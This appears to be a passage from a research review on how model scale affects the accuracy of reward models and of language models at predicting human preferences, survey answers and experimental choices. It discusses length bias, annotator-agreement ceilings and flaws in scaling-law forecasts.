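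The bigger problem for forecasting preferences is that the loss measures how well the network can tell whether two answers came from the same language model. It doesn't use people's choices, so a network could do this task very well without being able to predict which model's answers people prefer.

Dou and colleagues also built full versions of POLAR with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters and trained both on human rankings. If the power law continued to those sizes, the larger model's loss would be 5.6% lower. Yet the two performed similarly on tests of human preference. On questions about science and technology, for example, the smaller model beat the best rival by 24.9 points, and the larger one, with nearly four times as many parameters, beat it by 26.2.

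The larger version was more useful for training other models, so the researchers suspect that the preference tests are too crude to show its advantage. A Llama model trained with its scores averaged 56.3 over 20 benchmarks, against 52.7 with the smaller version. They may be right, although the gap was only about half a point for one of the other models they trained. But those benchmarks mostly test mathematics, programming, knowledge and the like, so they can't show whether the larger version is better at predicting what people like. Forecasting that from the power law would also require a stable link between POLAR's loss and its accuracy on human choices, and there is little sign of one in the results for the two full versions.

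### Experiments from 2026

Newer work also varies size, but it adds limited evidence about accuracy on human choices. *WildReward* (2026) trained preference models on feedback from ordinary conversations with chatbots and found that the 8-billion-parameter version consistently beat the 4-billion one. Two sizes are enough to show a direction but too few to show the shape of a curve. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models that output only a score improved little even up to 70 billion parameters, while judges, which explain their verdict in words, improved substantially from 7 to 32 billion. These results are evidence about size only to the extent that the models in each group were otherwise alike.

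Two other studies measured something different from accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, and measured the gain in reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) rated judges by the quality of the policies they helped to train. That quality generally rose with the judge's size, but not with every increase.

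### When the recipe changes

Askell and colleagues showed how much a single change to the training method can matter. After the model's initial training on text and before its training on a small preference dataset, they added a stage in which it compared millions of pairs from public sources. The pairs included better and worse answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and Wikipedia passages before and after editors removed vandalism.

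With only 500 pairs in the final dataset, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. This made accuracy rise more steeply with model size, so a forecaster who measured the slope without the extra stage would have underestimated the large models. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit to large models was smaller.

The format of the public data also affected accuracy. Askell and colleagues found that teaching the model to label each answer good or bad worked better than teaching it to rank the two, which surprised some of them. On average, labelling raised accuracy by about 5 points more than ranking did with 500 final pairs, and by 2 points more with 5,000. For comparison, the helpfulness formula forecasts that a successor with three times the current model's parameters and twice the comparisons would gain 1.8 points, 0.8 from size and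 1.0 from data. A change in data format could matter as much as that whole increase in scale, though its effect would probably be smaller with tens of thousands of comparisons.

Large changes in method can outweigh large differences in size. The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR beat a 72-billion-parameter version of the preference model WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on human preference tests. The two also differ in training data and method, as successive generations usually do, so a slope measured with a fixed training recipe could not have predicted the result.

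The answers being compared also change from one generation to the next. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. They suggested that good answers may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contained fewer of them, and that two high-scoring answers tend to be close in quality. As policies improve, people will compare more pairs like this. A new preference model could gain the forecast 1.8 points on the old comparisons and still score lower on new ones than its predecessor did on the old, because the new answers are better.

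## Why does scale help with some preferences and not others?

Most of the slopes in the early experiments come from preference models trained and tested on the same group of people's choices. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University trained WorldPM, a series of preference models, on votes from internet forums and then tested the models on data from other sources. With more training, the models kept getting better at spotting flawed answers, but not at predicting which of two answers people would like better.

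### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

The votes came from StackExchange. For each question, the researchers took two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and trained the model to give the higher score to the one with more. They collected about 15 million such pairs and used each only once. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open language model, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and measured log loss on twelve test sets during training.

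Three of the sets are adversarial and pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error or doesn't answer the question. Six are objective and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The other three are subjective and record which answer a person or model preferred. One takes its labels from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, another from the trained annotators of the HelpSteer2 dataset, and the third mainly from GPT-4.

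| Effect of more training pairs on test loss | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tests | Steady power-law fall | Steady power-law fall | Steady power-law fall |
| Objective tests | No gain on any of the six | Weak fall on two, rise on some harder ones | Fall on all six |
| Subjective tests | No fall | No fall | No fall, and little different from 7B |

On the objective tests, a forecast based on the two smaller models would have been wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose during training, while the 72-billion-parameter model's fell. Three sizes are too few to tell where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the change happens, or whether it is sudden.

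Progress wasn't smooth within a single training run either. The 72-billion model's training loss declined gradually until about 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly while the gradients, which determine the corrections to the network, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. Their explanation is a guess about a single run, but a line fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the drop.

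Scale does help models predict some human preferences. Accuracy on held-back StackExchange pairs, which are based on human votes, rose with both model size and training data. Accuracy went flat only when the models had to predict the subjective choices of other people, or of GPT-4. In a smaller trial, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs correctly predicted 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, and one trained only on the mathematics board predicted 62.9%. Perhaps a model soon learns the preferences that forum voters and Arena visitors share, and further training mostly teaches it preferences particular to forum voters.

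### Two points against eleven

Models trained on ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers show a similar contrast. Wang and colleagues also trained 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models on about 800,000 comparisons from a public collection called RLHFlow, instead of the forum votes. They tested these models on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One part, PPE-Human, consists of Arena votes, and the other parts have answers that a program can check. The scores below are corrected for style.

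| PPE test | 7B | 72B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference (PPE-Human) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 79.0% | 79.4% | 0.4 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 62.1% | 64.3% | 2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 62.5% | 5 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 75.1% | 82.3% | 7 |
| Knowledge (PPE-MMLU) | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11 |

Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters is about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 0.6 points on human preferences and 3.3 on knowledge. The 0.6-point gain is close to the 0.5 points that Bai and colleagues' helpfulness formula gives with the natural logarithm, although the data and models are very different.

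However, the table doesn't divide neatly into preferences and facts. The larger model gained no more on precise instructions than on human preferences, and almost nothing on mathematics. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark for preference models, also uses mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, on which the same two models differed by 11 points (76.6% and 87.8%). The gain from size therefore depends on which answers a benchmark compares, as well as on whether one of them is correct.

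### Longer answers and neater formatting

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective curves mainly to style. People who compare chatbot answers tend to choose the longer one. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a preference for length alone reproduces 57.1% of Chatbot Arena labels.

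WorldPM's models learned this shortcut early and then gradually relied on it less. On held-out StackExchange pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, accuracy reached 82% very early in training and then stayed roughly stable. On pairs where voters had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the training data. Predictions became less correlated with answer length as training data and model size increased. A larger model could therefore get better at judging content and still lose points on a test whose labels favor longer answers.

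A separate set of models supports the claim about size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained preference models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs and tested them on RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of each answer. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models built on Qwen3, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.9% when style favoured the correct answer, and from 54.8% to 70.1% when it favoured the wrong one.

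To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression to each subjective test:

R = αD + βZ

D is the difference between the two answers' scores, and Z contains their differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. α and β are the weights with which R best predicts the labels. This adds the labellers' average taste in style to every model's predictions, so a model that ignores length is no longer penalised for it. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the Arena votes and HelpSteer2, but stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's labels.

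The researchers also used the WorldPM models to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt in two benchmarks with AI judges. In Arena Hard, the judge is told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers. Scores there improved until about 10 million training pairs, and the 72-billion-parameter model was well ahead of the smaller one. In Alpaca Eval, the judge is told only to choose the best answer from a human perspective. Scores there closely tracked answer length, and the 72-billion-parameter model's score peaked after only 0.6 million pairs. The judges' instructions may not fully explain this difference, because the two benchmarks also use different prompts.

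Style leaves several results unexplained:

- Even after the correction, more forum data didn't reduce the loss on the subjective tests. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect other conflicts between forum voters' tastes and the labellers'.
- The correction barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, so a taste for length can't be the main reason why that curve was flat.
- In the RLHFlow comparison, the 72-billion model's lead on human preferences was 2.0 points with the correction and 2.1 without it. Something else must have kept it small.

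Some labels are also wrong, usually because the voter couldn't easily check the answers. One Arena question asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't have to, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The voter chose an answer that claimed to prove the statement. WorldPM scored the correct answer 2.6 points higher, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 93% probability that the voter would prefer it. WorldPM therefore received a penalty of 2.67, almost four times the penalty for giving each answer a 50% chance.

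Whether scoring longer answers higher is an error depends on what the predictions are for. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often like detailed answers for good reasons, and sometimes ask for them. A developer who uses the scores to train a policy may want to remove the effect of length anyway, to stop the policy from padding its answers. Someone who wants to forecast votes has to keep it, because a model that ignores length is worse at forecasting them in one respect. It is also easy to overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every preference model it tested, and some models trained on data meant to fix the problem scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

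### The agreement ceiling

Researchers can roughly estimate the agreement ceiling from how often people agree with each other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption in preference modelling, which is that each test label comes from one person drawn at random. Under that assumption, if people split 70/30 on every pair, a perfect predictor scores 70%, while two random people agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

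If A is the rate at which two people agree and every pair has the same split, then

ceiling = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

which turns 58% back into 70%. *TripScore* (2025) used a version of this calculation for three possible labels. Its annotators agreed on 71.7% of comparisons between travel plans, which implied a ceiling of 83.9%.

Real pairs don't all have the same split, so the formula's ceiling is too high. If people were unanimous on 16% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two people would also agree 58% of the time, but no predictor could expect to score more than 58%. Average agreement of 58% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 58% to 70%. Narrowing that range requires several labels for each pair, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many open datasets lack them.

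Measured agreement between annotators varies a lot with the task. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversation, three annotators agreed on the better reply only 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair agreed 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. Agreement was 78.1% in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where people compared how AI agents had handled private information, and close to 80% for the general prompts in *TaP* (2025). In *SocialArena* (2026), all three annotators agreed on 39.2% of items and two of the three agreed on another 52.5%, so two annotators picked at random would agree about 57% of the time. But they chose among four labels, and agreement is usually lower when there are more options.

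The ceiling also depends on how a test combines individual judgements into labels. If five people judge each 70/30 pair and the majority's choice becomes the label, that label matches the population's favourite 84% of the time, which raises the ceiling from 70% to 84%. Two tests can therefore have very different ceilings even when the same people judge the same answers.

Much of the disagreement between annotators comes from differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. In samples of these conflicts, the amount of detail in the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, an ambiguous request in about a fifth, and mistakes in the answers in 14% and 24%. When two annotators disagree over detail, a larger model can't predict both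 choices correctly if it doesn't know who is judging, but it might if it knew what each of them likes. Any ceiling on accuracy therefore applies only to predictors with the same information.

### Predicting the split

A model that can't predict an individual's vote might still predict how the votes will split. Standard preference models do this badly. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. One model with 27 billion parameters gave its preferred answer an average probability of 84% when the annotators agreed and 76% when most of them had rated the two answers a tie.

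When people split 70/30 on a pair, raising the predicted probability of the majority's choice from 70% to 95% increases the average log loss from 0.61 to 0.93. If a model becomes more confident as it trains, its loss on divided pairs can therefore rise even if its choices stay the same. This might explain part of the rise in loss on WorldPM's subjective tests, because the main curves use the models' unadjusted scores.

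Scale seems to help models predict the label most people choose more than it helps them predict how people divide between labels. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models from 8 to 671 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and four datasets on hate speech and emotions. They asked each model what share of people would give a label. Larger models tended to predict the majority's label better in 26 of 30 combinations of dataset and prompting method. They tended to predict the shares better in 21 of the 30, and in only 17 when the test was limited to items on which people were strongly divided. On HelpSteer2, even the best model's predictions of how much people would disagree about pairs of responses correlated weakly with their actual disagreement (0.23).

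Training on repeated human labels can help, but the gains are easy to misread. Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on the observed shares. On strongly divided HelpSteer2 pairs, their predictions were off by an average of 9 and 11 percentage points, compared with 18 for the best large model. However, most of those pairs probably had a three-to-two split, and a model that always answered 50% would be off by only 10 points on such a split. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, the small models could barely tell which pairs would divide people, so they may have learned little more than to predict shares near 50%.

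Some newer preference models are designed to predict disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to output a range of scores for each answer, which made it clearly better at telling disputed pairs from undisputed ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a whole distribution of ratings, and those distributions more often have several peaks when human ratings are polarised. Neither result shows how this skill grows with model size.

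### Three causes of a flat curve

A curve can stop rising because the model has reached the agreement ceiling, because the test rewards something the model has rightly learned to ignore, or because the model lacks a skill or some information. The right response depends on the cause, since more scale won't help at the ceiling but may eventually supply a missing skill.

Researchers need repeated labels to recognise a ceiling, because similar scores from several models can have other causes. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven preference models that scored between 59% and 84% on a benchmark that mostly tests whether models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On everyday subjective tasks, all seven scored between 60% and 69%. The paper concludes that people split about 70/30 on such tasks, but a weakness shared by the models could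 equally explain the scores. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of what a particular user would prefer, no model scored above 76% in any subject area, and larger models weren't reliably better. These models were far from the ceiling, since an "oracle", a reference predictor given privileged information, was almost perfect.

Accuracy on the Arena votes can also rise above 68%, unless the higher scores come from a large overlap between training and test data. Without the style correction, Wang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter RLHFlow model scored 67.6%. Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 models scored 65.3%, 67.6%, 69.5% and 70.6% on the same votes as size rose from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and their 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama reached 77.3%. The two teams' scores seem comparable, because both also tested an older model, ArmoRM, and got 60.2% and 60.6%.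 However, Liu and colleagues drew their training pairs from more than 40 public sources, and any overlap with the test would inflate their results.

A biased test shows up when researchers score two groups of pairs separately, those in which people chose the longer answer and those in which they chose the shorter one. These invented models have the same accuracy on 100 pairs:

| Invented model | Longer answer chosen (60 pairs) | Shorter answer chosen (40 pairs) | All pairs |
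|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 48 right (80%) | 20 right (50%) | 68% |
| Large | 42 right (70%) | 26 right (65%) | 68% |

The average stays flat even though what the model relies on changes a lot. Looking only at the second group would also be misleading. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from votes in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. Suppose 70% of people favour the longer answer in a pair. A perfect predictor will choose that answer, but the test includes the pair only if the voter was among the other 30%, so the predictor is always marked wrong. A model that scores higher on such a test may be less biased, or it may just underestimate how many people like long answers.

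Biased tests can also favour short answers. Wang and colleagues found that in the part of a programming test that came from Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the correct answer was usually the shorter one. They removed that part.

If accuracy is low even on pairs that everyone agrees about, and the errors don't follow style, the model most likely lacks a skill. Researchers can test this by supplying what they think is missing and checking whether accuracy rises. A larger model was enough on WorldPM's harder objective tests, but facts about an individual user will probably help more than extra parameters in predicting that user's taste.

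Scale may help more with the Arena votes when models are trained on better comparisons. Liu and colleagues had people check some of their data, then used those examples to guide language models in checking the rest. Their Qwen3 models gained about 1.4 points on the Arena votes per doubling of size, more than twice the rate of Wang and colleagues' RLHFlow models, though over a lower range of sizes. In an earlier trial, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve their average score across several benchmarks, while adding checked pairs did.

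## Do larger models predict people's answers and choices better?

Scale has a clearer effect on predictions of survey answers and experimental choices than on predictions of which chatbot answer people will like. Ziems and colleagues found that predictions of survey answers and experimental choices improved steadily, on average, with training compute in all three areas they tested. But extra compute helped little for some populations and tasks.

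### Eighty-five models and three kinds of prediction

The three areas were opinions, choices in experiments, and changes over people's lives:

- The opinions come from the World Values Survey. The model has to predict the answers of groups defined by country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity, and town or countryside. The data cover 17 places, and each group has at least 30 respondents per question.
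- The choices come from Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. Many are bandit tasks, named after slot machines, in which a person keeps choosing between options with unknown payoffs. A transcript might show that key T paid 80 points, Y paid 81 and P paid 61, and the model has to predict which key the person pressed next.
- The life changes come from Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that questioned the same people in up to six waves between 1986 and 2019. The model sees a person's earlier answers and has to predict one from 2019.

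The 85 models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, used the same architecture and were trained on text from the same web collection. Their training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on more, so Ziems and colleagues took the best combination at each level of compute and fitted a line through those points. Compute explained 97% of the variation in loss for the psychology experiments, 88% for the life changes and 85% for the opinions.

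Each line is fitted to one model per budget, so, as with POLAR's curve, the good fit can't rule out a slight bend in the trend. Still, the models learned to predict surveys and experiments from web text alone, without being trained specifically to do so, as the argument from text prediction would suggest.

The models were also tiny by current standards. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, Yi 1.5 34B, an open model from 2024 trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, took over 7,000 times as much compute to train as the largest of the 85.

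### From loss to accuracy

Lower loss is of little use to a social scientist unless predictions also become more accurate. The 85 models were too weak to show how loss relates to accuracy, so Ziems and colleagues used 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and fitted a second curve from loss to accuracy for each task. Some of these curves are straight lines, while others are S-shaped, so that as loss falls, accuracy barely changes at first, then climbs, then levels off.

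In one bandit experiment, the best open model correctly predicted 72% of choices, with a loss of 0.7. The second curve implies that 90% accuracy would need a loss of 0.2, which would take about 40 times the compute if the compute trend holds.

The same calculation is much less encouraging for life changes. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, had 65% accuracy and a loss of 0.9. Raising accuracy by five points would require a loss of 0.54 and over 1,000 times the compute. It is hard to tell how good 65% is without knowing how many people gave the same answer in 2019 as in the previous wave, because a program that always repeated the last answer would predict all of those answers correctly.

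Ziems and colleagues also estimate that accuracy on life changes could not rise above about 77%, but this can't be a real ceiling on what people's past answers reveal. It is roughly what the straight line gives at a loss of zero (65 + 5 × 0.9/0.36 = 77.5). A model with zero loss gives the correct answer a probability of 100% every time, so it must be 100% accurate, and the line has to bend somewhere before that point.

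A forecast that chains two fits fails if either is weak. These five experiments from Psych-101 show both kinds of failure:

| Experiment | Compute to loss (r²) | Loss to accuracy (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with independent payoffs | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Choosing products from reviews | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Risky choices | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Bandit with linked payoffs | 0.00 | 0.75 |

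In the forgetting experiment, more compute reliably lowered the loss, but a lower loss barely predicted accuracy. In the bandit with linked payoffs, where learning that one option is good helps you judge the others, more compute didn't lower the loss at all. Of the 22 experiments that Ziems and colleagues rank, seven have an r² below 0.3 between loss and accuracy and one has no compute trend, so for more than a third of them, scale alone gives no usable forecast of accuracy.

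The proposed explanations for the failures differ from case to case. People's attitudes to risk vary from one session to the next, which limits any predictor much as the agreement ceiling does. Other experiments compare people with and without amnesia or schizophrenia, and web text may not describe these groups' choices well. When payoffs are linked, people and models may use different shortcuts to work out which options go together. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and each rests on one or two experiments.

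A weak trend could also mean that small models can't yet make good use of a long transcript. To check this, Ziems and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion on Psych-101, then tested them on five experiments with weak trends and two with strong ones. The largest model significantly beat the smallest on both experiments with strong trends, but on only one of the other five, a study of how students' patience relates to their choices. On the remaining four, including experiments on risky choices and linked payoffs, neither family improved significantly with size.

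This makes it less likely that the small models merely had trouble with the format. However, the test set had only 520 transcripts for the whole collection, so a modest gain on a single experiment could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Canada, Pakistan and Myanmar

For each of the 35 open models, Ziems and colleagues combined results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and other skills into one score for general ability. Differences in this score explained 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted people's opinions in Canada, but only 8% in Myanmar and 6% in Pakistan.

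For Canada, success at predicting opinions was most closely linked to scores on common-sense tests and least closely to scores on programming tests. This is another reason to doubt that a model whose gains come mainly from programming will predict opinions much better.

The weak results for Myanmar don't mean that compute made no difference there. Among the 85 controlled models, it explained about 90% of the variation in loss for Myanmar. Several of the psychology experiments show a similar mismatch:

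| Task | Fit with compute, same recipe (r²) | Fit with general ability, open models (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with independent payoffs | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Opinions in Myanmar | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Bandit with a very large number of options | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Bandit with linked payoffs | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The two columns correspond roughly to scale and generation. Training a larger model on the same text should improve predictions for Myanmar, but there is little reason to expect the same from switching to another developer's model that does better on general tests. The last row shows the reverse, with generally stronger models doing somewhat better on a task where compute alone made no difference to the small models.

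Ziems and colleagues attribute the gap between countries to the training text. They searched a billion tokens of it for the names of ten large cities in each of eight places, and found 27,107 mentions for Canada and 761 for Myanmar. The more often a place's cities appeared, the more closely models' general ability tracked how well they predicted for that place (a rank correlation of 0.8).

With eight places, this can only be part of the explanation. Pakistan's cities appeared 3,627 times, almost five times as often as Myanmar's, yet the link with general ability was weaker for Pakistan. City names are also a crude measure, since an English news report about Karachi may contain nothing about how people there would answer a question on family or religion.

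### Would 83 times the compute be enough for Myanmar?

Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They measure error by KL divergence, the extra log loss from using a model's predicted distribution instead of the real one, which is zero when the two match. The lowest average error among the open models was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. For a group evenly split on a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.23 would correspond to predicting an 80/20 split, and 0.48 to predicting 89/11.

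The trend line for Myanmar has a slope of −0.25. They divide 0.48 by 0.25 to get 1.92 tenfold increases in compute, and 10^1.92 is 83. This assumes that each tenfold increase takes 0.25 off the error itself. But in the equation they give for their scaling laws, the slope applies to the logarithm of the loss. On that reading, each tenfold increase multiplies the error by 10^−0.25, or 0.56, and 83 times the compute gives

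0.48 × 83^−0.25 ≈ 0.16

which corresponds to predicting about 76/24 for the evenly split group.

| Compute | Error if the slope applies to the loss | Error if it applies to the logarithm of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10× | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83× | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000× | −0.27 | 0.09 |

The appendix calls the Myanmar trend "log-linear", which can mean either kind of line. The two readings hardly differ for the first tenfold increase, but only the logarithmic one makes sense for a long forecast, because KL divergence can't be negative and a line that falls by 0.25 at each step must flatten before it reaches zero.

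Even a perfect model wouldn't score zero, because the survey gives only an estimate of what each group thinks. With 30 respondents and four possible answers, chance produces an average divergence of about 0.05 between the sample and the population (three divided by twice the number of respondents). If the error keeps shrinking by the same factor, getting from 0.48 to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute. Both calculations also apply a slope estimated from very small models to the best of the 35 much larger ones.

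### Twenty datasets and 45 models

Tests of released chatbots are less encouraging. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets on opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality and humour, with participants from more than 130 countries. It tested how well 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters predicted the distribution of each group's answers.

Their score compares a model with a guess that gives every option the same probability:

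S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people)

The distance is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train. The uniform guess of 50/50 is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 90/10 is off by 10 points and scores 67, while one that predicts 30/70 is off by 50 and scores −67. The benchmark divides by the uniform guess's average distance over a whole dataset, because on a question that splits people evenly that distance is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

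Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. Developers have replaced all the leading models since then, so 40.8 was the best result in early 2025 and is not a measure of today's limit.

Scores rose with model size in every family that Hu and colleagues could compare. They describe the trend as log-linear, but the gain from each doubling in size seems to shrink among larger models. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. Each doubling added about 10 points between the first two and about 3 between the last two. Extending the earlier slope would have predicted a score of about 36 for the largest model. How a model was built also mattered, since the 32-billion-parameter base version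 of OLMo-2, an open model, scored 15.9, higher than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model's 13.3.

Letting models reason longer before answering didn't help. A 4,000-token reasoning budget lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. Two other models improved by about a point or less. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb. They tested few models, but the result matters for forecasting because longer reasoning has been a major source of progress on other tasks.

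Scores had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues calculated these figures from only eight models, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from below zero to almost 0.9 for mathematics. It is therefore uncertain which correlation is larger, and a new model's MMLU-Pro result may not be a reliable guide to how well it will predict people.

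The average also covers very different tasks. The top models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy theories and jokes, even the best models often predicted answers less accurately than the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues link this to training that discourages objectionable views, which could make it harder for a model to predict the answers of people who hold them.

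Scores also fell, by 1 to 5 points depending on the model, when the prompt named a particular group by an attribute such as age or religion. The drop was largest for religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2). The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

### Why instruction tuning helps when people agree

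Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people give the same answer, but made them worse on questions that divide people. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally popular. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two options.

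The reason is that each stage of training rewards something different. A base model learns to match frequencies. If 60% of similar texts continue one way and 40% another, its loss is lowest when it predicts 60/40. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for each answer it gives. If one answer earns slightly more reward than the other, the model gets more reward by giving that answer nearly every time, and only a penalty for diverging from the original model limits this. This suits a chatbot, which has to give each user one answer, but it makes a survey forecast leave out the minority's answers.

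Tuning also teaches a model to do what the prompt asks, which helps with every question. Hu and colleagues estimate that direct effects like this added 6.5 points on average, while narrower distributions subtracted 1.7. Some of the gain may come from their method, because they read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to write down percentages, which works better for tuned models.

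Tuned models usually did better than their base versions above 10 billion parameters, but often did worse below that. The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored −21.4, far below what a uniform guess would score. Scores also rose faster with size among tuned models, so a rate of improvement measured on base models may not hold for the chatbots built from them. This caveat applies to the compute trends found by Ziems and colleagues, who tested only base models to avoid the narrowing that tuning causes.

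A developer can instead train a model for prediction. Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained on Psych-101, beat its base model and kept more of the spread of opinion. But it scored 8.5 on the benchmark, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.6. Most of the benchmark's questions are unlike the experiments in Centaur's training data. Nobody seems to have combined the strengths of the two approaches yet.

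### Larger models and changing beliefs

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs, appears to contradict the trend with size. It used data from 341 people who rated from 0 to 4 how much they believed statements about immigration or fuel, then saw other people's ratings and could change their own. The researchers gave 12 open models each person's demographic details and personality scores, and had the models go through the same steps.

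Proma and colleagues conclude that larger models don't always do better, which they see as a challenge to the usual expectations about scale. That is true across the whole set. The closest match to people's initial ratings came from a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, whose error was 0.09. But comparing the smallest and largest models in a series gives a more favourable picture:

| Series | Parameters | Error in initial ratings (KL divergence) | Pull towards others' ratings |
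|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B → 27B | 2.57 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 8B → 70B | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B → 32B | 0.26 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gpt-oss | 20B → 120B | 0.81 → 0.48 | 0.53 → 0.38 |

The last column is a correlation that shows how strongly ratings moved towards those of others, which was 0.32 for people. In three of the four series, the larger model was closer to people on both measures, and in the fourth, size made little difference. Improvement with size wasn't steady, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a much larger error (0.76) than the 1.7-billion one. All the models were still far from matching people, since two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.006.

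More capable models may even be at a disadvantage on this task. Two thirds of the statements were false, and the reasoning models tended to reject them. People gave the statements an average rating of 2.3, while the largest gpt-oss model gave them 1.2. The model may have judged the facts better than people did, but the task was to predict what people with incomplete knowledge believe. A model that knows more has to set its knowledge aside to do that, and these results suggest that models don't do so automatically.

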